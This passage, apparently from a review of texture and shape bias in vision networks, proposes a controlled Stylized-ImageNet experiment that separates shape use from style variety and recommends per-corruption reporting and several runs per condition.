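None of these experiments changes how much a network uses shape while keeping the variety of its training images the same. Stylized-ImageNet could be adapted to do this. An experimenter would divide the 79,434 paintings into 1,000 groups of about 79, assign one group to each class, and repaint every photograph in a style from its class's group. A network trained on these images could then use texture to identify the class. A comparison network would train on the same photographs repainted with the same paintings, but assigned at random so that texture doesn't predict the class.

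The comparison is flawed because each class would appear in 79 styles in one training set and in many hundreds in the other. Training a third network on a single group of 79 paintings shared by all the classes could correct for this. Style would then be uninformative about class, but each class would still appear in only 79 styles. If using shape makes networks robust, both networks trained with uninformative styles should do better on corrupted images than the one trained with informative styles. If variety within each class makes them robust, the network trained with many hundreds of styles per class should do better than the other two.

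The experimenter would also have to use more than one test to check that the networks differ in their use of shape. Results should be reported for each type of corruption, because an average can hide a trade-off such as the one between noise and fog. If shape is responsible for the robustness, the gains should appear wherever the outline stays visible, whereas if augmentation is responsible, they should be largest on corruptions that resemble the altered training images.

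Finally, each condition needs several networks. *BiasBed* (2022), a testbed for methods that reduce texture bias, found that training with some of these methods is unstable and that some published algorithms have no statistically significant effect on the bias they are meant to reduce. Many of the comparisons above provide only a difference of a few points between two single networks, which could come from chance in training.
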